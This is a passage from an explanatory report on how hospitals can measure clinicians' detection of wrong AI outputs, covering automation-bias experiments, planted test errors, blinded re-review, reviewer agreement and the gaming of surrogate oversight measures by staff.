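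The researchers planted no errors. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the assistant got many of them wrong by itself:

| | Physician saw the suggestion | Physician did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations with a wrong suggestion | 51 | 47 |
| Physician's first diagnosis matched it | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |

Physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 40% of comparable consultations in which they had no AI suggestion. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened without the AI, which accounts for only about eight. The 57% alone would therefore make automation bias look more severe than it was.

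Even those eight are uncertain. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the odds of matching a wrong suggestion were 2.08 times as high when the physician could see it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 5.19. The data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in the odds to a fivefold increase. The sample of 98 consultations is too small to settle the matter, though two more years of similar trials might.

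If the assistant was right in all the remaining consultations, physicians agreed with it in 82% of them when they saw its suggestion and 64% when they didn't. Seeing a suggestion then raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and 16 when it was wrong. These crude figures suggest that physicians moved towards the AI's suggestions without distinguishing right ones from wrong ones. They still benefited overall because the AI was right more often than not. After adjustment, the right diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it.

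A study of brain scans used the same readers as their own baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers rated 20 scans twice, with and without AI marks. An aneurysm is a dangerous bulge in an artery, and some of the AI's marks pointed at harmless variations in the vessels. The table gives the share of readings in which the reader correctly rated such a scan as unremarkable:

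| Readers' experience | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% (19 of 30) | 23% (7 of 30) |
| Moderate | 60% (18 of 30) | 47% (14 of 30) |
| Very experienced | 63% (19 of 30) | 63% (19 of 30) |

The baseline shows that the inexperienced readers were as good as the others at recognising a harmless vessel until the AI disagreed with them. From the right-hand column alone, they would seem less able to do so. The baseline also shows that the very experienced readers made as many mistakes without the AI as with it, so the AI did not cause their mistakes. But with nine readers in three groups, one unusual person could have produced much of the pattern.

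Some experiments define automation bias without accounting for the baseline. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation in which residents read breast images, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. By that rule, a resident who would have chosen the same wrong category without the AI counts as biased. In the Spanish consultations, the rule would have classified all 29 matches as bias.

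The baseline does not replace d, because an error that the clinician would have made anyway does as much harm as a copied one. But the baseline helps in choosing a remedy. If clinicians copy errors from the AI that they would otherwise have avoided, a different display or order of work may help. If they would have made the same mistakes without the AI, they need better diagnostic skill or a second tool that fails on different cases.

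### What carries over to practice

Sánchez treats evidence from simulated reading experiments as a "signal" that can generate a hypothesis but not demonstrate an effect. One reason for caution is that a laboratory differs from a clinic in several ways that could change d. Some could raise it and others could lower it.

AI errors are far more frequent in laboratory experiments than in clinical practice. The AI was wrong in half of its answers over the whole heart-sound session, half of the recommendations that the misled group in Pakistan could consult, 30% of the mammography suggestions and 22% of the message drafts. At UC Davis, physicians found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of real drafts. Researchers raise the error rate because showing a clinician 50 errors at a rate of 1% would take 5,000 cases. Clinicians who seldom see an error probably look less hard for one, as studies of rare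 targets in other kinds of visual search suggest, so laboratory experiments probably overestimate d.

Inserted errors can raise or lower d, depending on how obvious they are. Researchers who insert "clinically significant" errors may make them easier to see than a tool's own errors, while those who pick harmless vessels that resemble aneurysms make them harder to see. Researchers can also attach a wrong answer to an easy case as readily as to a hard one, but a real tool probably fails more often on difficult cases, where the clinician is likely to fail too. The Spanish consultations support this, because physicians who never saw the assistant's wrong diagnosis reached it themselves 40% of the time. Those cases were chosen for their difficulty, so the overlap is probably smaller in an ordinary clinic. Still, experiments that spread errors evenly over easy and hard cases probably overestimate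 d for natural errors.

People usually take more care when they know they are being assessed, which should also raise d. The Spanish physicians knew from the recruitment material that the researchers would assess their diagnostic accuracy. Some designs work against this effect. Schlicker and colleagues gave participants no warning of the decline and told them that the AI was highly accurate, which may have made them less suspicious than a doctor who has heard colleagues complain about the tool. Neither experiment can show how large the effect is, because neither compared participants who expected wrong outputs with participants who didn't.

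The lack of a real patient probably lowers d. Unlike the family doctor with the drafted note, a physician who edits a reply to an invented patient has no memory of the patient and can check the draft only against what the researchers provide. Participants in the heart-sound experiment knew the patient's age group and sex and where on the chest the recording came from, but not whether the patient was breathless. Vinas and colleagues invented the disease, so participants could not rely even on general medical knowledge. None of these experiments varied how much patient information participants received, so a lower d is plausible but untested.

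Clinicians lose some of this advantage in real work. Schlicker and colleagues point to fatigue, competing demands and time pressure, which their experiment, held in a quiet room with good headphones, did not reproduce. A doctor who knows the patient well but has 36 seconds for the message may catch no more errors than one who has never met the patient and has unlimited time.

The effect of having no real consequences is harder to judge. *Do as AI say* (2021), an experiment in which physicians received advice on eight cases through a website, acknowledges that a web-based task cannot fully capture the risk in a decision. Participants with nothing at stake may not bother to check, which would make d too low. But where overriding carries more legal risk than accepting, as with the thyroid warning, clinicians may override less often in real life than in an experiment. For a drafted message that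 could harm a patient under the doctor's own signature, the threat of liability may make doctors check more. The experiments here don't test either possibility.

Finally, the participants are volunteers and often early in their careers. Volunteers may like and trust technology more than their colleagues do, which would lower d, or they may be unusually conscientious, which would raise it. Cusacovich and colleagues think their online recruitment may have favoured physicians comfortable with digital tools. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how far they followed the labels, which suggests that enthusiasm may matter little.

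Less experienced readers followed wrong advice more often in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, so a sample full of students and residents probably gives too low a d for a department of specialists. Such a sample may still be right for a night shift staffed by junior doctors. In the heart-sound experiment, experience made no difference, perhaps because only 11 participants had much experience.

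Nobody has measured most of these biases, so their combined effect is unknown. A hospital therefore can't use the 33% from the message experiment to estimate how many errors remain in the drafts its own doctors sign. Comparisons within an experiment are safer, because the artificial setting affects both groups. For example, two groups of physicians might see the same invented cases at the same error rate, and one might catch more errors because it has a better display. The size of that improvement may still differ in practice, particularly where errors are rare.

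One trial in real care appears to contradict the laboratory results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes from physicians whose patients had used a chatbot called PreA with notes from physicians whose patients had not. A classification program could hardly tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments.

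The chatbot had no visible effect on the notes, which is reassuring but only weak evidence that the physicians checked its assessments. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the physicians, their notes would look much the same whether they had examined its assessments carefully, copied them or never opened them. These behaviors would produce different notes only where the chatbot was wrong, and comparing all the notes together could easily hide a few such cases.

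## Test errors and blinded re-review in live care

To learn how clinicians respond when an AI tool is wrong, a hospital needs wrong outputs from ordinary work. It can plant errors among the real outputs, or have other clinicians re-examine a sample to find the tool's own errors. Planted errors are as easy to count as those in an experiment, but planting them involves deceiving staff. Re-review avoids deception and covers the errors the tool really makes, but it takes far more work.

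### Fake threats in airport scanners

Airports already test security screeners with planted targets. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals that the object is fake, and the screener examines the image again without it. The screener's hit rate, the share of fake threats detected, corresponds to the detection rate d. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

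The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their score. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the score is good enough for these uses. The study covered nearly 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, at a rate of 2.9%.

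They began with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. It rises with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

new reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here r is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. Four times as many tests raise a reliability of 0.7 to about 0.9. The number of fake threats each screener needed was:

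| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual. The numbers rose over time because the average hit rate climbed, which bunched screeners' scores near the maximum. The screeners may have become better at finding threats or learned to recognise the stored pictures.

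The score also has to reflect performance with real threats. The airport regularly sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake threats had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item, which would raise a 79% chance to roughly 85%. Scores on the fake threats therefore predicted how well screeners found real items, but screeners found a larger share of the fake threats. A hospital could likewise use planted errors to compare two displays, or one year with another, but shouldn't assume that clinicians who catch 90% of planted errors also catch 90% of the tool's own errors.

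The airport data also lacked a usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. A hospital would need to record the equivalent, its false override rate f.

Planted targets can also reveal bad working conditions. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes an airport study in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. A hospital could respond to a similar result by shortening reading sessions, without ranking individual staff.

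### Rare errors are easier to miss

Fake threats also keep screeners used to finding something, which matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a laboratory baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

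| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six, so the cancers were visible. The difference in wrongly flagged cases could be due to chance, but its direction is consistent with radiologists using a higher threshold for flagging a case when cancer is rare.

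The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, and interruptions or tiredness in the clinic could account for part of the result. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain it, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. The estimate is also rough, since 15 misses out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 44%.

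Wrong outputs from a good AI tool are rare too, so this result supports the suspicion that laboratory experiments overestimate d. A hospital that plants many test errors gets its data quickly, but it also makes errors more common, and the same effect may then change the behaviour it wants to measure.

Chen and Howe tried to exploit that change by adding fake targets to a search task, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, which used blurred disks as tumours, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not clearly improve. The participants were young volunteers, not radiologists, but the result suggests that frequent planted errors could make clinicians override more AI outputs, including correct ones. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

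### Planting an error without involving a patient

A breast-screening unit, for example, could adapt Evans and colleagues' procedure to measure how often its radiologists catch a false all-clear from an AI tool.

The unit first tells the radiologists that test cases will appear in their work during the coming year. It asks for their consent and for approval from an ethics committee. All 14 radiologists in the 2013 study had agreed in writing, and none reported recognising an inserted case.

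The unit then chooses retired mammograms with known answers, some with biopsy-confirmed cancer and some from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Each gets a fictitious name, birth date and identification number, but keeps the true year of birth so that the age fits the image. The unit attaches an AI all-clear to some of the cancer cases, preferably one the tool actually gave for that image. The other retired cases carry correct AI outputs, so that the unit can estimate f and readers can't assume the AI is wrong whenever a case looks recycled. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, an earlier airport study, recommends a large library of representative threats, and the same advice would apply to AI errors.

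Software slowly adds the test cases to the queue of mammograms that radiologists read in batches, hours or days after the examination. Each test case carries a hidden label. When the radiologist submits a decision, the software records it and uses the label to block the report before it can produce a recall letter, a bill or a medical record entry. The unit has to test thoroughly that this works before it adds the first case.

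The last step is to tell clinicians which cases were tests. In the 2013 study, radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report, so those who had missed a cancer were not told at the time. A hospital could instead tell every clinician as soon as their decision is locked and show them the error. Clinicians would learn more this way, but might be unusually suspicious of the next few AI outputs. Telling them at the end of the session avoids most of that suspicion.

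This procedure suits images that clinicians read away from the patient. It doesn't suit sepsis alerts, because an alert for an invented patient would send a nurse to an empty bed. It doesn't suit drafted notes either, because the family doctor would immediately recognise a note about a visit that never happened. The hospital would instead have to insert an error, such as a wrong dose, into a real patient's draft and rely on software to remove it before it did any harm. If the software failed, the hospital itself would have put the error into the patient's record. That risk is hard to justify when an experiment with invented patients could answer much of the same question.

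No hospital seems to have published a report of planting wrong AI output in live care, though some may do it privately. The closest precedent found is the 2013 study by Evans and colleagues, which planted cancer cases rather than AI errors. They called their method a "challenging ad hoc process" but thought a routine version could assess individuals or groups.

### Objections to planted errors

The most serious objection is that tests could harm patients. Even with retired cases, the automatic stop might fail, or a test might delay the reading of a real scan. Clinicians might also dismiss a strange but real result as another test. The hospital can reduce these risks by keeping tests out of urgent queues and requiring staff to treat every case as real until the software identifies it as a test. Buser and colleagues warn of a subtler risk in airport screening, where screeners may assume a bag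 is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake threat. Clinicians who see many planted errors and few natural ones could similarly come to think that the tool errs only in tests.

Staff may also object to being deceived. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the fake targets because they believed that a clinic could not deceive professional radiologists. But people can consent to being tested without knowing which cases are tests, as the hospital radiologists did. Airport screeners also know that the system monitors them. Such consent answers the objection fairly well when participation is voluntary, but less well when the employer asks for consent and keeps the individual results.

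Test cases take up some of clinicians' time. The radiologists in the 2013 study each saw about eight in nine months. At the laboratory session's pace of under two minutes a case, a department would spend about four hours in total on 62 wrong outputs and 62 correct ones. Preparing the cases would take longer. Clinicians might also work more slowly on real cases. In one of Chen and Howe's experiments, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target when there were many fake targets, compared with 13.5 seconds otherwise.

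Planted errors, like those in laboratory experiments, may be easier or harder to catch than the AI tool's own errors. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* used reports containing 127 deliberate errors and acknowledges that such errors can't capture the variety of natural ones. To learn about natural errors, the same researchers had to examine 800 consecutive real reports, in which they found 117 errors.

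### Why the sample must include accepted outputs

In blinded re-review, a second clinician judges a random sample of cases without knowing what the first clinician decided. The second clinician can also read an image without seeing the AI output, and the hospital compares the answers afterwards. A reviewer checking an AI-drafted note has to see the draft, but can be given the original version and a recording of the visit without seeing what the doctor changed.

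Hospitals may be tempted to review only overrides, since there are fewer of them and each records a disagreement. Suppose clinicians override 50 outputs and reviewers find that 40 of those outputs were wrong:

| | Tool made 50 errors | Tool made 200 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 160 |
| Detection rate d | 80% | 20% |

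The reviewers see the same 50 overrides in both cases. They can tell the hospital that 80% of overrides were justified, but not whether clinicians caught most of the tool's errors or hardly any.

Verification bias arises whenever the decision under study affects which cases get checked. In *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, Li and Wang (2026) list partial verification among the problems for AI tools in that field. They add that datasets with complete test results may leave out the low-risk nodules that matter most for avoiding biopsies.

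Asking the treating doctor to report errors has the same flaw as the physicians' ratings at UC Davis, because errors the doctor misses go uncounted. In the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating physician fills in a detailed inventory of the errors they detect in each AI-generated discharge document. This inventory can't produce a detection rate because it leaves out the errors they miss.

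### Correcting for unequal sampling

A hospital can review overrides and accepted outputs at different rates, as long as it knows both rates. It then weights each reviewed case by the number of cases it represents.

Suppose clinicians handle 10,000 outputs, override 300 and accept 9,700. The hospital reviews half of the overrides and one in twenty of the accepted outputs:

| | Reviewed | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated total wrong |
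|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 150 | 120 | 2 | 240 |
| Accepted | 485 | 6 | 20 | 120 |

The estimate of d is 240 / (240 + 120), or 67%. Without the weights it would be 120 / 126, or 95%, and the hospital would think that almost no wrong outputs got through. In the same sample, the 30 right outputs among the reviewed overrides represent 60, and the 479 among the reviewed acceptances represent 9,580, so the estimate of f is 60 / (60 + 9,580), or 0.6%.

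The weighted estimate is still imprecise because it depends on only six missed errors. If that number had by chance been two, d would have been 86%, and if it had been thirteen, 48%. To make the estimate more precise, the hospital needs to review more accepted outputs, since reviewing the remaining 150 overrides would barely help.

Another AI model could help find missed errors faster by ranking the accepted outputs from most to least suspicious. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to audit AI systems' decisions in 300 replayed or written cases. A language model scored every decision, and the researchers sampled the sequences it flagged at a higher rate than the rest, then used weights to correct for the uneven sampling. Because they also sampled unflagged cases, errors that the model overlooked could still enter the estimate. Clinicians still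 had to make the final judgement. The model rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians.

Chen and colleagues also cite a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. If the other 48 are missing because clinicians rejected them, d was about 42% (95% confidence interval 33% to 51%). Such figures from live care are scarce. This one covers only harmful recommendations and depends on someone's judgment of which ones were harmful.

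### How many outputs a hospital has to review

The number of wrong outputs needed to estimate d within a given margin is approximately

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / margin²

For a d of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62 wrong outputs. With planted errors, the hospital needs only those 62. With a simple random sample, it has to review enough outputs to come across 62 that are wrong:

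| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs to review for a margin of 10 points | For a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 620 | 2,460 |
| 5% | 1,240 | 4,920 |
| 2% | 3,100 | 12,300 |
| 1% | 6,200 | 24,600 |

At five minutes a case, 3,100 reviews take about 260 hours. Safer tools require even more reviews because their errors are rarer. The formula also treats every wrong output as independent evidence. If some clinicians catch nearly all errors and others catch very few, a department needs more than 62 errors, spread over many clinicians.

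A large department can collect enough errors to estimate d, but doing so for individual clinicians is usually impractical. Suppose a clinician checks 20 outputs a day on 230 days a year, and the tool is wrong 2% of the time. Reviewers would have to re-examine 3,100 of the year's 4,600 outputs to find the 62 errors needed to estimate the clinician's d within 10 points. If the hospital instead planted one error per 100 outputs, the clinician would see one every five working days and would need about 16 months to see 62. A department of 20 such clinicians would together see 62 in about 16 working days.

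A margin of error of 10 points may be too wide to distinguish one clinician from another, since colleagues often differ by less. If clinicians varied as much as the airport's screeners did, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require an average of 214 planted errors per clinician, or more than four years of testing at that rate. The radiologists in the 2013 study saw about four planted cancers each. A radiologist who found three of four would have a detection rate of 75%, with a confidence interval from 30% to 95%.

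### When reviewers disagree about what is wrong

Test errors and blinded re-review both need a reference standard. For a planted cancer case, a biopsy supplies it. In re-review, the standard is often another clinician's opinion, which varies between clinicians.

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

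A kappa of 1 means reviewers always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose reviewers call half of all outputs wrong. Two reviewers who decided by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time. If real reviewers agree 64% of the time, kappa is (0.64 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.28.

In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, ten people with clinical backgrounds each rated the same 50 AI decisions, all of which the language model had already flagged as errors. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.28 on whether the decision contained an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable.

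The raters may have agreed on most decisions despite these low values. When nearly every case falls into one category, chance agreement is high, and kappa can be low even though people usually agree. If the raters had called 90% of the decisions errors, a kappa of 0.28 would correspond to 87% agreement. The pilot also left out decisions that the model classified as sound, some of which would have been easy to agree on. But the formula does not explain all of the disagreement. In the main study, physicians confirmed an error in only 84 of 150 flagged decisions.

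Even modest disagreement about which outputs are wrong can badly distort an estimate of d when errors are rare. Clinician A in the earlier example caught 40 of 50 wrong outputs and overrode 10 of 950 right ones, so A's true d is 80%. Suppose a reviewer labels 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones as wrong. The reviewer's list of errors then contains 40 real errors, of which A overrode 32, and about 48 right outputs, almost all of which A accepted. A's d measured against this list is about 37%.

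This reviewer judges 94% of the outputs correctly. If two such reviewers made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 89% of outputs, with a kappa of about 0.33. So with a kappa near the pilot's value, the estimate of d could be less than half the true figure.

Shared mistakes instead raise the estimate. If the reviewer also misses the 10 errors that A missed, because the signs are faint or both learned an outdated guideline, those errors aren't counted and A's d appears to be 100%. Two reviewers who miss the same errors would have excellent agreement, so a high kappa can't rule this out.

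In their main study, Chen and colleagues handled disagreement by having three people rate each decision and taking the middle score. A senior physician settled the 23.0% of decisions where the scores were far apart or someone formally disputed a critical decision. This produces a more defensible standard, but at three ratings each, a hospital's 3,100 outputs would require 9,300 ratings before any senior review.

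A cheaper option is to count only errors that a biopsy, a blood result or a recording of the visit can settle. The same raters agreed much better on whether a final diagnosis was acceptable than on potential harm (0.63 and 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). d would then cover fewer kinds of error, but people would interpret it in much the same way. For disputed errors, a hospital could report d under both a strict and a lenient definition. If clinicians had overridden 60 of the 150 decisions the model flagged, all of them among the 84 that physicians confirmed as errors, d would be 40% if every flagged decision counted as an error and 71% if only the confirmed ones did.

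Radiology departments have long done something similar through peer review schemes such as the American College of Radiology's RADPEER. When a radiologist compares a new scan with an older one, they also score the colleague's report on the older scan. This fits easily into the working day and covers reports that nobody had questioned. But the reviewer can see the colleague's report, which may encourage agreement, and knows what the new scan shows, which can make an old lesion look more obvious than it was. Evans and colleagues cite estimates of the share of cancers missed on earlier mammograms that range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewers knew about the later cancer.

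Re-review of AI oversight needs strict blinding. Chen and colleagues showed raters only the evidence available at the time of each decision, locked each answer before revealing more, and hid what the treating clinicians did next. However, they told raters the final diagnosis, which helps to identify missed risks but reintroduces some hindsight bias. A hospital could instead reveal the diagnosis only after reviewers have committed to an answer, then report how many of the supposed errors they had recognised without it.

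## Whether the measures track real oversight, and what happens when clinicians are judged by them

Planted errors and blinded re-review can estimate the detection rate d, but both cost too much to run all year. Between audits, a hospital has to rely on cheaper figures such as override rates, review times and edits. These figures are useful only if they follow d. A measure that did so would pass four tests:

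- Clinicians who do better on the measure catch a larger share of wrong outputs.
- The measure changes when somebody makes the tool worse.
- The measure means the same thing for another tool or department.
- The measure keeps its meaning after clinicians learn that managers will judge them by it.

### Why correlation with d is not enough

A correlation between clinicians would satisfy only the first requirement. Drug researchers have long known that relying on such a correlation alone is dangerous, and in 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice published criteria for surrogate endpoints. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four. The treatment must affect the real outcome, it must affect the surrogate, and the outcome must depend on the surrogate. The fourth, which is the hardest to meet, is that patients with the same surrogate reading must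 have the same average outcome with or without the treatment.

For oversight, the "treatment" is any change the hospital makes, such as a new display or a timer. Suppose radiologists catch 2% of errors for every second they spend on an output, so a radiologist who spends 20 seconds has a d of 40% and one who spends 40 seconds has a d of 80%. Review time and d are then perfectly correlated. The hospital now blocks the accept button for the first 15 seconds, and everyone waits for it to unlock and then works as before. Average review time rises from 30 seconds to 45, average d stays at 60%, and the correlation is still perfect. But a 35-second review used to go with a d of 70% and now goes with 40%, so the last criterion fails. A hospital that looked only at review times would wrongly conclude that oversight had improved.

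The real outcome can even move in the wrong direction, as *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows. In a trial of finasteride, fewer men on the drug developed prostate cancer, but a larger share of their cancers were high-grade, the kind more likely to kill. Similarly, if a hospital rewarded doctors for the number of errors they corrected in drafts, they might fix more misspelled names and fewer wrong doses.

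The same article warns against applying a surrogate from one treatment to another. Statins and combined hormone replacement therapy both lower cholesterol, but statins reduce heart disease and the hormone therapy increases it. A review-time rule that works for a chest X-ray tool may likewise fail for a tool that drafts discharge letters.

Even a measure that meets all the criteria may not cause good oversight, because something else can affect both. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes this problem in drug trials. For example, a tired doctor may review outputs faster and catch fewer errors, but requiring slower review would not make the doctor less tired.

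### An experiment that recorded both

Few published studies seem to have recorded both a surrogate and error detection in the same people. The closest one found, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), used ordinary drug alerts and 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees. The students prescribed for invented patients, and each scenario contained one dangerous prescription. The system warned about it in some scenarios and was off in others. In the rest, it missed the dangerous drug and warned about a harmless one. Students could look up any drug in a built-in reference, and a log recorded which pages they opened and for how long.

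Students who did not open the page for the dangerous drug generally missed the error more often, and faulty alerts made students less likely to open it. Opening the page was therefore associated with detecting the error, as a surrogate should be. But with faulty alerts, 46% missed the error despite opening the page, compared with 35% when the system was off. If that difference is not due to chance, opening the page fails the last Prentice criterion, because it gave less protection when alerts were faulty.

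Viewing time was a weaker guide to whether students caught the dangerous prescription. Those who missed it spent 24.7% of their time in the reference, and those who caught it spent 28.4%. Task length made a much larger difference. The share was 33.6% when students had three drugs to prescribe and 19.5% when they had eight, so a cut-off chosen on short lists would flag many careful students on long ones. Viewing time did rise when alerts were faulty, to 26.6% from 18.2% with correct alerts.

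Differences between students accounted for only 23% of the variation in viewing time. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging viewing time over about 14 scenarios per student would give a reliability of 0.8. The airport study needed an average of 214 planted threats per screener for the same reliability, which helps explain why surrogates are attractive, although a reliable measure can still be only weakly related to d.

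### The evidence so far

The table applies the four tests to each measure. It omits blinded re-review, which is a way of estimating d itself.

| Measure | Tracks d between clinicians | Responds when the tool gets worse | Holds for another tool or department | Survives being a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Untested | Supported (laboratory) | Contradicted | Untested |
| Edit rate | Untested | Untested | Contradicted | Untested |
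| Review time | Supported weakly (students) | Supported (students) | Contradicted for fixed cut-offs | Untested |
| Source-opening | Supported (students) | Supported (students) | Untested | Untested |
| Trust questionnaires | Contradicted | Supported, but with a delay | Untested | Untested |
| Unaided skill | Contradicted | Contradicted | Untested | Untested |
| Planted errors | Supported (airports) | Untested | Untested | Supported (airports) |

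The override rate in the heart-sound experiment was clearly higher when the AI made more errors. Participants overrode between 9% and 29% of its answers in the first block, depending on how many caught its one error, and 58% in the last block, when every answer was wrong. But the rate also depends on the tool's accuracy, so a rate measured on one tool can't be applied to another. Edit rates can't be applied across tools either, since the surgeons at UC Davis edited heavily even though they gave perfect scores to the drafts they rated.

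Clinicians' unaided skill is a worse measure of oversight than one might expect. In the aneurysm study, groups of readers with similar unaided results differed widely once they saw a false AI mark. In the heart-sound experiment, unaided skill stayed level while the tool's performance fell sharply, so measuring that skill would not have revealed the problem.

The evidence on questionnaires is mixed. In the experiments with meaningless drug labels, physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how strongly the labels influenced them. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals who use generative AI for documentation, found that those who trusted it more reported checking less completely. On average, respondents said they verified 70% of the drafted content. But both trust and checking were self-reported, and clinicians who skim the safe passages and study the risky ones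 could also report 70%.

The evidence for the "contradicted" cells is stronger than for the "supported" ones, because one good counterexample can show that a measure doesn't carry over, while most of the support comes from single studies of students, screeners or laboratory volunteers. The last column has the fewest entries, so hospitals that used these measures in appraisals would have almost no evidence of the effects.

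### A study that would settle the matter

Researchers could recruit 50 radiologists from several hospitals and, with their consent, give each of them 600 retired images over 20 weekly sessions. The AI output would be wrong on 60 images, to measure d, and right on 540, to measure the false override rate f. At two minutes an image, this would take each radiologist 20 hours. During the same months, the hospitals' logs would record overrides, review times and source-opening in the radiologists' real work. A parallel study could measure edits using notes drafted from simulated visits.

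Researchers have to compute the surrogate measures and d from different cases. If both came from the same images, the override rate would tend to correlate with d automatically, because every caught error is also an override. With separate cases, researchers could predict each radiologist's d using a formula fitted to the other 49 radiologists and see which measures improve the prediction.

Chance would hide part of any relationship:

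observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of d)

If radiologists differ as much as airport screeners do, 60 errors per radiologist would give d a reliability of about 0.53. A surrogate with a reliability of 0.9 would then show a correlation with d of only 0.69 if the true correlation were perfect, and about 0.41 if it were 0.6. Fifty radiologists are just about enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.41 from zero.

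The remaining tests need experiments within the study. In later sessions, researchers could secretly give a random half of the radiologists a worse version of the tool and check which measures change. They could also tell a random half that review times will count in their annual appraisal. If review times rise and d does not, review time has failed as a target. Prentice's last criterion requires that, within each experiment, radiologists with the same score on a measure have the same d in both groups. Finally, researchers would apply the same formula, without refitting it, to another tool in another department.

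### Satisfying a measure without checking

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. Kirchhoff and colleagues cite this danger when they advise against using the similarity between a draft and the signed note as a standalone target for managing performance or paying hospitals. The other measures are just as easy to satisfy:

| Measure | How to satisfy it without checking | What might expose this |
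|---|---|---|
| Minimum override rate | Override a few harmless outputs each week | Re-review shows that the overridden outputs were right |
| Minimum review time | Open the case and answer email until the timer ends | Review times bunch just above the limit |
| Edit rate | Change "due to" to "because of" | Wrong doses and drug names stay in the signed notes |
| Recorded reasons | Choose "will monitor" every time | The patient never has the blood test |
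| Source-opening | Open the file and close it at once | Files stay open for a second or two |
| Planted errors | Learn what test cases look like and warn colleagues | Staff catch old test cases more often than new ones |

Some of this behaviour can occur without bad intent. A doctor who has already read and properly checked a note during the visit may resent the timer and wait for it to run out.

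Some health services have extensively gamed the measures used to judge them. England's ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In the early 2000s, inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" recorded times to bring them under the limit. At the Phoenix hospital of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, official figures put the average wait for a first primary-care appointment at 24 days for a sample of 226 veterans. The department's inspector general reported in 2014 that these veterans had actually waited 115 days on average, and that about 1,700 veterans were waiting without being on the official list.

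Results were better at Penda Health, which showed clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their colleagues', and where physicians also found fewer errors in care. Penda coached the clinicians and sped up the tool at the same time, which suggests that a visible measure doesn't have to corrupt behaviour if staff also get help with the work it measures.

### Ignored AI warnings in court

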